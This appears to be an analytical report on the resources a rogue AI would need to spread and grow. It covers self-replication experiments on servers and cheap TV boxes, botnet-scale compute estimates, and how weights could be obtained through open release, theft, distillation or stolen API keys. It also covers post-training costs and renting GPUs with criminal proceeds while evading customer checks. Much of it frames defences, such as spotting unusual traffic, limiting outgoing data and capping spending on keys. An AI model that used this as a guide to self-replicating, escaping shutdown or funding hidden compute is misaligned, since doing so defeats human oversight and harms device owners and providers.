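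The results for each stage support their claim about the trend. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but almost always failed to move the weights across and get the model running. Opus 4.6 did no better at breaking in, so all of the improvement came in the installation. Earlier tests described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* showed a similar pattern, in which models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it. Casanova-Mazet, a commentator quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, also considers the trend to be the new part.

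O'Reilly's objection is much stronger against the 81% itself. If an agent could break into only 1% of well-defended servers, then with the same skill at installation it would get a working copy onto fewer than 1% of them. The Palisade figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a model could spread across the real internet.

Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips. Only a small fraction of the servers on the internet have such chips. A rogue AI that could run on ordinary household devices could spread to far more machines.

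### Fifteen TV boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman looked at devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. They divided replication into five steps, which the Czech news report *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (volny.centrum.cz) lists as finding a device, gaining the ability to run programs on it, copying the model over, getting the model to run, and starting again from there. The researchers tested parts of this sequence in separate experiments.

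In one experiment with unfamiliar hardware, Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, got a model running on eight of nine types of machine, which ranged from small hobbyist boards to data-centre chips. According to the Czech report, its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation of the agent passed its notes to the next.

Another study tested whether cheap devices could run a fairly capable model. The researchers ran Gemma4-26B-A4B across 15 connected off-brand TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. No box had more than 4 GB of memory, and the model's weights take 13 GB even at 4 bits, so one box could not hold it. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a 500-token answer, somewhat less than a page, would take 21 minutes. The smallest unit that can run this model therefore costs about $825 at shop prices.

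For the whole sequence, the researchers used eight Android devices emulated in software on Google's cloud. They left the devices open, so the model had no real security to overcome. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but they did not do so effectively.

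GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server, because the emulated devices were much too small for it, and installed Llama 3.1 8B on each of them instead of copying itself. The experiment showed that a large model on good hardware can place small models on unprotected devices, but not that those small models could continue on their own. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports Anthropic's caveat that its experiments did not demonstrate a rogue AI spreading across real household devices.

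The main obstacle was thus that the only model that could finish the job was too large for the cheap devices. Splitting GLM-5.2 over more boxes would hardly help. With as many parameters per box as in the Gemma experiment, it would need about 430 boxes. If they were in different homes, with a delay of 50 milliseconds between each box and the next, the delays alone would add up to more than 21 seconds per token, so writing 100,000 tokens would take almost 25 days.

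In the Palisade tests, however, Qwen3.6-27B, which is about the same size as Gemma4-26B-A4B, copied itself in a third of its runs. But Palisade's agent had to install a model on only one well-equipped server and could hand the installation to a second agent, while the models in the Anthropic test had to work through eight small devices. Qwen3.6-27B also uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token, about seven times as many as Gemma uses, so it would probably be much slower on TV boxes. Together, the two studies suggest that models of this size are close to the threshold for copying themselves, and that whether they succeed depends on the task and the hardware.

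### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect the mismatch to disappear soon. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to estimate how quickly small models are improving. If the trend continues, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. They think small models that can really replicate may be possible soon after that.

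The forecast assumes that a general score predicts a specific skill well. That is fairly doubtful here, because the small models struggled to combine many steps without a mistake, and two models with the same average score can differ in how reliably they do that. The forecast also covers only the simplified test. A model that passed it would still have to get past real security and run on very slow devices.

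At the start of December 2026, the forecast had a few weeks left, and small models had improved. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, beats the newer Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks. But in the first independent test on real coding work, Inkling ranked below Qwen because it read the code and never edited a file. That looks a lot like the weakness Zhou and Freeman found. Coding tests don't measure replication, so neither result shows whether the forecast has come true.

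### Two million devices and 40 H100s

How much computing power could a rogue AI get by hijacking a huge number of cheap devices? Zhou and Freeman took the Kimwolf botnet as their model. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices, and Kimwolf, which ran ordinary malware, had more than two million at its peak according to Tom's Hardware. (Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* gives more than 1.8 million.)

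If 15 devices run one copy of Gemma4-26B-A4B, two million devices run about 133,000 copies. At 0.39 tokens a second each, the copies together produce about 52,000 tokens a second. Zhou and Freeman equate this to roughly 40 H100s, which implies about 1,300 tokens a second per H100. An H100 that handles many requests at once may well produce more. If it produced 5,000 tokens a second, all two million devices would match only about ten H100s. The speed of 0.39 tokens a second was also measured on devices sharing one local network, and devices in separate homes would be slower.

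Forty H100s fill five servers. At the prices Air and colleagues give, they would rent for $100 to $160 an hour, so the fleet supplies about as much computing as a customer could rent for $72,000 to $115,000 a month. It takes 50,000 hijacked devices to match one chip. Botmonster Tech reports that two older gaming cards run Inkling 2 Mini at about 200 tokens a second, which is as much text as some 7,700 TV boxes would generate with the similar Gemma model.

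The total also overstates how useful the fleet would be. Forty H100s can work through one long task quickly, but each of the fleet's 133,000 machines is very slow. A task that needs 100,000 tokens in sequence would take any one of them about three days, and adding more machines would not shorten that. Such a fleet suits work that divides into many small independent pieces.

A rogue AI can't always rent 40 H100s, and a cloud company can switch off rented ones immediately. Zhou and Freeman stress that a system spread over household devices has no central point to shut down. They imagine it as a slow "digital slime mold", though they think a rogue AI might equally break into data centres or trick people into paying for its computing power. Defenders should judge a fleet of household devices mostly by how hard it would be to remove, since that is its main advantage.

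The estimate is also specific to TV boxes. A real system could use better hardware where it found some, and it would not need to put a model on every device. Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid in which ordinary code does the routine work and a model handles only unexpected situations. This would need far less computing power per device, but it would look much more like the malware that defenders already know.

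### Why 6,300 agent-years is not 6,300 years

Ordinary malware can start running on a new device within seconds, but setting up a model takes a lot of tokens, which slow devices take a long time to generate. Zhou and Freeman estimate that at the speed of the TV boxes, setup would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. At 0.39 tokens a second, the Gemma times correspond to roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens.

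Tom's Hardware calculated from this that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years. Two million devices at 28 hours each comes to 56 million hours, or about 6,400 years. This is the total effort, which would equal the elapsed time only if a single agent set up every device in turn.

Copies can work in parallel, so if each one sets up another every 28 hours, the number doubles every 28 hours. One device becomes about 2.1 million after 21 doublings, which take 588 hours, or less than 25 days. Setting them all up still takes more than 6,000 years of work in total, but half of that work happens in the final 28 hours, when about a million copies are running. With Gemma on groups of 15 boxes, reaching 133,000 copies takes 17 doublings, or 50 to 106 days at the estimated set-up times.

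Those are best cases for the rogue AI, because they assume that every attempt works, nobody removes a copy, and finding the next device takes no time. Suppose that in each 71-hour period, half of the copies succeed in making another and defenders remove a tenth of the copies. The number of copies then grows by 40% per period instead of doubling, and takes about 104 days to reach 133,000.

Defenders have time to notice growth this slow, and they have some clear signs to look for. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a trade-off between speed and stealth, because each new copy may require a transfer of several gigabytes, and devices that share a model send one another unusual traffic. For example, it would be very unusual for a TV box to receive 13 GB from an unknown device and then exchange data constantly with 14 others.

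In this example, gains and losses both rise in proportion to the number of copies, so the fleet does not face the kind of growth trap that held back households with a cow and no cart. If it can grow at all, it can grow from a single group of 15 boxes until it runs short of vulnerable devices. Defenders can shrink a fleet of any size by removing more than half of its copies in every 71-hour period.

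## Getting a strong model without training one

A rogue AI needs a model to run on its hardware. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a file. The weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 TB, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. They fit on an ordinary hard drive and take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

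A rogue AI can skip the training run if it can get a copy of a trained model or use one that somebody else is running. It can do this in four ways, which differ most in how easily others can stop them.

| Route | Distance behind the frontier at the start | What the rogue AI still needs | When others can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Two to six months | Hardware to run the model | Before publication |
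| Stolen weights | None | Hardware, and a way past the developer's security | Before the theft |
| Distillation | Usually somewhat behind the stronger model | A weaker model, many answers from the stronger one, and hardware for training | While it is collecting answers |
| Paid access | None | Money or somebody else's account | At any time |

### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a proprietary model on the market first reached each open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Earlier releases mostly fall in the same range, including Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

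Other measures give similar results. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used the Epoch Capabilities Index in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* and found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months in their group's October 2025 estimate. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can finish. Mozilla campaigns for open models and so has a reason to prefer a small gap, but its figure is close to the others.

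The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity, which matters more than most skills for an AI in hiding. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, argues that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in this area. It cites Z.ai's model, which could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That example still implies a lag of about five months, so the committee and the evaluators disagree mainly about whether a gap of that size is safe.

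All these figures overstate what a small actor can run, because they describe the best open model, which is usually very large. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips. In the Mozilla report, the best open model of any size scored three points below the top of the index, the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below, and the best for a single GPU scored 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a gaming card match the frontier within a year or less. A rogue AI with one such card might therefore be closer to a year behind the frontier than to two months behind.

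Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the best model in existence is probably larger than the gap to the best one for sale.

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can take them back. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that somebody can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products, and that tracing the results is much harder than finding a piece of equipment. The committee estimates that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of computing. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and ban the accounts responsible, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case in which Anthropic did so. An open model has no account to ban, so defenders have to look for the hardware running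 it.

### What theft would add

Theft would give a rogue AI a frontier model, perhaps even one that its developer has not released. But if the AI waited, it could download a model of roughly the same strength for free, two to six months later going by the recent record. Theft therefore gives it a head start of a few months in capability. Theft is more useful to an AI that wants a particular set of weights, for instance because they are its own.

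In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, grade a developer's security by the strongest attacker it should withstand. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a budget of about $1,000, and level 2 a professional with about $10,000. Level 3 should stop criminal groups with up to $1 million, as well as insiders. Level 4 should withstand an ordinary operation by a leading state intelligence service, and level 5 that service's highest-priority operations, with budgets of up to $1 billion. The researchers thought level 5 was out of reach in 2024 and would take years of work and government help.

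Budget alone would place a small rogue AI at level 1 or 2, which probably understates the threat. Its skill may be far greater than its budget suggests, since it can work around the clock without wages. An AI that already does work on its developer's computers is an insider, which puts it at level 3 even if it has no money.

Developers' published aims fall short of RAND's top security levels. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. It designed these measures to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not states or sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels and recommends higher ones as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. Outsiders have little means of checking whether either company meets its aims.

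Limiting outgoing data is one defence that uses the size of the file. With a cap of 10 GB a day, transferring 1.56 TB would take 156 days. By then an open model might well have caught up, in which case the thief would have gained almost nothing.

No theft of a leading company's frontier weights appears to have been publicly confirmed as of early December 2026. Lesser models have leaked. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights appeared on a public forum within about a week. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Both companies had shared the weights with outsiders, which frontier developers seldom do. The lack of confirmed frontier thefts is only slightly reassuring, because a victim might not notice a theft or might not announce it.

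### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation requires only the stronger model's answers, not any file from its developer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that three Chinese companies distilled Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

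An exchange with 1,000 tokens of question and 2,000 of answer would cost about 9 cents at the current price of Claude Fable 5.2, which is $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If every exchange were that length, sixteen million would cost $1.4 million, and DeepSeek's 150,000 about $13,000. Long coding sessions would cost several times more, but even these are cheap next to a frontier training run. An actor can also buy as many or as few answers as it likes.

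How much distillation helps is much less clear. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies say it cuts both the time and the money needed to train a frontier model. But Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed relatively little, if anything, to Moonshot's Kimi K3.

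The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports some evidence that Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's answers. A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, and a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. But a model can learn a name from its training data without gaining much skill. A clean test would train the same model with and without the stronger model's answers and compare the results, and none of the parties to this argument has published one for K3.

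The timing doesn't settle how much distillation matters either. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing data on copying attempts in April 2026. If open-weight developers kept up mainly through distillation and the defences worked, their lag should have grown afterwards. Moonshot's lag fell from 95 days with K3 in July to 64 days with K3.1 Pro in November. The defences may have failed, or distillation may never have mattered that much.

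A small rogue AI would also lack the strong model, expert staff and large clusters that Moonshot had. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips. A small actor could more realistically start from an open model and improve one skill. DeepSeek's reported $10,000 fine-tuning of V3 suggests that this can be affordable.

Developers can block accounts and look for large volumes of similar questions. Anthropic traced the smallest of the three campaigns as well as the largest. Complete prevention looks unlikely, because companies also buy records of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) explains. The stronger model can also be open. Thinking Machines, an American company, reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its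 Inkling model. An actor that does the same on its own hardware has no supplier to cut it off, although this gives it nothing beyond what open models can already do.

### Frontier capability by the token

Some AI agents consist of little more than a few text files. OpenClaw, a free program that became very popular in early 2026, keeps an agent's character, instructions and notes in files of about 50 KB, and sends every question that needs thought to a commercial model over the internet. To copy itself, such an agent only has to put the files on another server and start the program there. It doesn't have to copy a model's weights, which in Kimi K3's case are about 30 million times larger than the files. Some writers on AI safety call agents that might spread this way "personality self-replicators".

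This route has practically no minimum size. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the same price for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as for Claude Fable 5.2, and Google offers a free tier for one of its Gemini 4 models. The 100,000-token task that would take a home computer 28 hours with GLM-5.2 costs $4 in output from either of the two leading models, plus the cost of input. Renting eight H100s, enough to run a compressed GLM-5.2, costs roughly $14,000 to $23,000 a month. The same money buys 360 to 580 million tokens of output from either leading model. Most small agents would write far less than that in a month, so they would get a better model for less money.

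An agent that uses a developer's hosted model depends on computers the developer controls. Even if the agent has escaped its operator's control, the developer can read every request it sends, and the model may refuse them. If the developer blocks the account, the agent stops working at once. If the developer finds a reliable way to recognise such agents, it can stop all those using its model on the same day, wherever their files are. Recognising them may be difficult, because a careful agent's requests look much like those of ordinary software and the large providers handle an enormous number of requests.

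Companies can also choose their customers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic sells it only to organisations that pass a verification programme or use its enterprise security product. A rogue AI without a legal identity would have to deceive the people who check, or use someone else's account.

One theft suggests how much it might get from an account like that. In March 2026 attackers stole an access key from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 of model credits in three weeks (SC Media, *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft*, 2026). At Fable 5.2's price, that would buy 15 billion tokens of output. METR did not notice at once because its normal use was heavy and the key had no spending limit. A limit costs little and would have reduced the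 loss even if nobody had noticed the theft. A thief can use the model only while the stolen key works, but can keep running a stolen copy of the weights.

An agent that expects a ban can keep an open model in reserve. If it has to switch, it falls behind the frontier by the length of the open-weight lag, and it needs hardware it didn't need before.

### How fast a copy ages

A set of weights keeps its capabilities over time but falls behind as newer models improve. That matters for an actor that competes with them, whether by selling work at a falling market price or by attacking systems that newer models defend.

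Measured in days, the ageing is trivial to work out. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 days behind in 29 days, because every day without an update adds a day to the lag. Measured in capability, the gap after t months is

g + r·t

where g is the gap at the start, in points on some index, and r is the number of points the frontier gains each month. If the actor can tolerate a gap of G points, its copy lasts (G − g)/r months.

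Edwards and Emberson found that the best open models were on average 8 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026, which score 150.0 and 158.2 in the Epoch AI data. Those models came out eight and a half months apart, so the frontier was gaining about one point a month. But an 8-point gap with a four-month lag would suggest two points a month. The frontier moves in jumps, and open models arrive at irregular times between them, so a gap in points doesn't convert neatly into a lag in months. It seems best to try both rates.

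| Largest tolerable gap | Frontier copy, 1 point a month | Frontier copy, 2 points a month | Best open model, 1 point a month | Best open model, 2 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 8 months | 4 months | Already at the limit | Already at the limit |
| 16 points | 16 months | 8 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 24 points | 24 months | 12 months | 16 months | 8 months |

The faster rate may be more accurate for late 2026. On Raschka's scale, which is different, the best proprietary score rose by roughly 14 points in the 12 weeks to the start of September and by roughly 31 points in the next 10 weeks. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, but they show how quickly a copy can fall behind when the best models improve suddenly.

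A rogue AI can switch to newer models, however. Moonshot promised Kimi K3's weights for 27 July 2026, according to The Insider, and released K3.1 Pro's 100 days later. K3 was 95 days behind the frontier at the start, so somebody who kept it would have been 195 days behind by 4 November. Switching to K3.1 Pro that day would have cut the lag to 64 days. The lag of an actor that always downloads the newest open model therefore rises and falls but doesn't keep growing.

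That depends on other people continuing to publish models. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If the strongest open developers stopped publishing, existing copies would become outdated with nothing to replace them.

If a rogue AI's goals are in its weights, switching to another company's model also hands its servers and money to a system with different goals. It could leave the new model written instructions, as an OpenClaw agent does, but it couldn't be sure the new model would follow them. A rogue AI that cares about this risk may prefer to run an older copy of itself and try to improve it.

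### What further training would cost

Companies routinely improve existing models, a stage developers call post-training. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a base from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The cheapest form of post-training is to train the model on a set of good examples.

Take a model the size of GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, and suppose it uses 40 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter in use for every token, so a billion tokens of examples need

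6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

An H100 working at 40% of its top speed would take about 170 hours. At $2.50 to $4 an hour, that costs roughly $400 to $700.

Fine-tuning a model costs little, but it requires many chips at once. The usual method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the machine has to store the corrections to the weights as well as the weights themselves. For GLM-5.2 that is 11.9 TB, or 149 H100s, whereas ten are enough to run the model at 8 bits. The job takes little more than an hour on 149 chips, but it can't run on 15, even slowly, because the weights and corrections don't fit in memory. The actor can instead leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, which needs not much more memory than running the model. Add-ons work well for narrow skills but less well for large amounts of new knowledge.

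Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, has become a major way to improve reasoning and coding. It costs more because the model has to generate all the attempts. Suppose it tries 100,000 tasks 16 times each and generates 20,000 tokens per attempt, or 32 billion tokens in total. If an H100 generates 1,000 tokens a second, this takes about 8,900 chip-hours, and training on all the output takes another 5,300. Twenty H100s could do this in about a month, at a cost of $36,000 to $57,000. The attempts don't depend on one another, so scattered machines can share the work of generating them. A real project would also have failed runs, and it would need a supply of tasks and a reliable way to check the answers.

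An actor with modest criminal income could afford these sums. If post-training adds u points a month, the gap between an old copy and the frontier grows by r − u instead of r, and it stops growing only if u is at least as large as r. A small actor might manage that for one skill for a while, but it is unlikely to do so for all skills, since frontier developers do the same kind of training with far more chips and also replace the base model. Fresh answers from the newest frontier model would help it most, but to get them it needs an account that the developer can close.

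## Renting, buying or hijacking more computing power

A compressed copy of GLM-5.2 needs five H100s, and a month of reinforcement learning like the one above needs 20. An actor that wants to keep growing has to get from five chips to 20, and later perhaps to 2,000 or 100,000. It can rent the chips, buy them or hijack them. If it already runs inside an AI company, it can also try to use the company's chips.

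Computing power is in principle the easiest of the large inputs to divide, because cloud companies sell it by the chip and by the hour. It becomes harder to get when an actor needs many chips in one place, or needs so many that the seller wants to know who is paying.

### What the market sells

In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 from a specialist cloud company cost $2.74 an hour in an index of completed rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different data, so the difference isn't necessarily a discount. At $2.74 an hour, one H100 costs about $2,000 a month.

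H100 rental prices vary a lot between sellers. The cheapest marketplace charged about $0.95 an hour in June, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Cheapest H100 rental per hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 since 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The biggest general-purpose clouds rent out H100s only as whole servers of eight. Amazon charges $47.76 an hour for a server reserved and paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price per chip with a one-year commitment at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October.

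| Unit | Price per H100-hour | Shortest commitment | Smallest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip on the cheapest marketplace | $0.95 | One hour | $1 |
| One chip from a specialist cloud | $2.74 to $4.50 | One hour | $3 to $5 |
| Eight-chip server reserved from Amazon | $5.97 | One day | $1,146 |
| Eight-chip server on a one-year contract | $2.35 | One year | $165,000 over the year |

The yearly contract has the lowest price of any normal commercial offer in the table, but it saves money only for a customer who keeps the chip for more than about six months. A year at $2.35 an hour costs about $20,600 per chip, which would also buy a little over six months at $4.50 an hour. A rogue AI may well expect to lose its account within six months, in which case it would do better to pay the higher hourly price.

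Rents have also risen since January, by 35% for H100s, 120% for B200s and 160% for H200s, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A budget that paid for 100 H100s in January would pay for only 74 at the higher price. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand chips of every type had sold out in early 2026 and that the customers who held them wouldn't give them up, so money wasn't always enough to get them. A company with a long contract keeps its chips through such a shortage, but an actor that rents by the hour and loses its account may be unable to find other chips to rent.

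By December, prices for small and large blocks of GPUs seemed to be diverging. Contract prices for Nvidia's newer B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November, according to SemiAnalysis figures in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX operates one of the largest clusters, replied that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed matters little, and rising significantly for large blocks with good networking. Musk gave no figures and was trying to rent chips at the time, so this is a market participant's impression. It makes technical sense, though, because customers for large blocks are also paying for fast links between the chips. A hundred blocks of 1,000 GPUs in different places contain as many chips as one block of 100,000, but they are much worse at training a single model.

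So the indivisible input here is the connected block. An actor that only wants to run more copies doesn't need one. It can rent servers one at a time from any seller that has them, for about $16,000 a month each at the October price. If the copies on a server earn more than that, the actor can afford to keep it and save towards another.

Providers also run credit checks on customers who want large blocks of computing power, because the providers have often borrowed money to buy the chips. In July 2026 Nebius raised about $775 million in loans backed by its GPUs and by its customers' contracted payments, according to Asianet Newsable. Such a lender wants to know whether those customers will still be paying in two years. An unknown customer could offer to pay the whole sum in advance, but such a large payment would also invite scrutiny.

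If the AI buys its own server, no cloud company can switch it off. But a new eight-H100 server has typically cost around $300,000, or about 19 months' rent at the October price. The AI would also need a building with enough power and a person to sign for the delivery. Nineteen months is a long time for a purchase to pay off when the AI has to hide and may lose the machine at any time.

### Which customers have to identify themselves

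A general duty for American cloud companies to identify their customers has been slow to arrive. The US Department of Commerce proposed one for foreign customers in January 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, described it as not yet enacted in a version based on a copy from March 2025. ("KYC" stands for "know your customer", the checks that banks use to confirm who somebody is.)

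A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but it targets Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across data centres that work as one. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which rent for about $1.5 million a month.

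The rule doesn't really fit a rogue AI, which has no headquarters, but its side effects might still catch one. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Bureau expects exporters to keep records of foreign data centres' identity checks, and exporters must treat missing information as a warning sign. Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that Nvidia goes further, asking specialist cloud companies for a list of their customers and each one's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment.

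If that is right, both the cloud company and Nvidia know the name of anybody who rents several thousand chips. A customer with eight chips may be on the same list, but nobody has much reason to examine it closely. Cloud companies also have commercial reasons to be stricter with bigger customers, since an unpaid bill for 1,000 chips costs them far more than a bill for one. Many start new accounts with a low limit on GPUs, sometimes zero, and raise it on request. Renting therefore gets harder as the actor grows, even though the price per chip hardly changes.

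### What criminal income would buy

Suppose a rogue AI wanted 100,000 H100s for 4.5 months, which is about the scale of a frontier training run. It would need

100,000 chips × 4.5 months × 730 hours a month = 328.5 million chip-hours

At $2 to $3 an hour, that comes to between $657 million and $986 million. At the October price of $2.74 it is $900 million, and at Nebius's on-demand price it is almost $1.5 billion. If the provider required a full-year contract at $2.35, the total would be about $2.1 billion, most of it for months the actor didn't need.

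Criminals have made that kind of money. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them, took between $800 million and $900 million a year worldwide in 2024 and 2025, according to the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis. The table shows how many H100s various sums would rent at $2,000 a month each.

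| Sum | H100s for one month | H100s for one year |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5 | Less than one |
| $1 million | 500 | 42 |
| $75 million (a record single ransom, paid in 2024) | 37,500 | 3,125 |
| $1.5 billion (the Bybit theft) | 750,000 | 62,500 |

The bottom rows are only theoretical. Nobody could rent 750,000 H100s on the open market, and even 100,000 would be hard to rent without attracting attention. A bill of $900 million over 4.5 months is $200 million a month. Nebius's whole AI cloud business took in $575 million in the second quarter of 2026, or about $192 million a month. A company of that size would have had to drop every other customer to serve this one, and it would certainly want to know who it was. Only a few companies are much bigger, and they mostly use their largest clusters for their own work or for customers they know well.

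The actor could try to appear small by renting 132 blocks of 760 chips under 132 names. Each name would need its own documents and source of money, and one careless link between two accounts could expose both. The actor would then have 132 separate clusters, which suit running copies much better than training a frontier model.

Stolen money is also hard to spend in large amounts. Two months after the Bybit theft, the exchange's chief executive said that investigators had lost track of about 28% of the money. Exchanges had frozen 4%, and investigators could still trace the other 68% or so. The untraceable part was worth roughly $400 million, less than half of the $900 million bill. Some brokers will take traceable money at a discount, but it is hard to spend at a large cloud company with auditors and lenders.

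The ransomware totals are also misleading because no single gang receives all the money. LockBit, one of the largest, collected at least $500 million over more than four years, according to US prosecutors, and most of that went to the affiliates who carried out the attacks. A rogue AI whose copies pooled their income wouldn't have to pay affiliates, and it might be more productive than any existing gang. But one large block of computing power would cost $900 million, nearly twice the prosecutors' minimum figure for LockBit, and the AI would have to earn that without becoming a target for every police force that pursued LockBit.

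Even a single $10 million ransom would pay to rent about 417 H100s for a year, enough to run about 80 compressed copies of GLM-5.2. Criminals have collected ransoms of that size many times. A lack of money therefore seems unlikely to stop a capable rogue AI from renting hundreds of chips, and a successful one might afford thousands.

### How much hardware smugglers have moved

Smuggling into China shows that people can move very large amounts of AI hardware illegally. In 2026, US prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into the country, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). These are charges, not convictions. At $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be roughly 40,000 to 67,000 chips. The Center for a New American Security,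 an American think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

Illicit trade has therefore reached the scale of a frontier cluster, at least in total, but a rogue AI would need advantages like those of the buyers and smugglers to do the same. The buyers in China could pay through ordinary companies and install the servers openly in their own data centres, under a government that doesn't enforce American export law. The alleged smugglers had senior jobs at Super Micro, which made the servers. A rogue AI backed by a state, or by a large company that wanted to work with it, might get hardware in the same way, but the state or company would own the servers and could unplug them.

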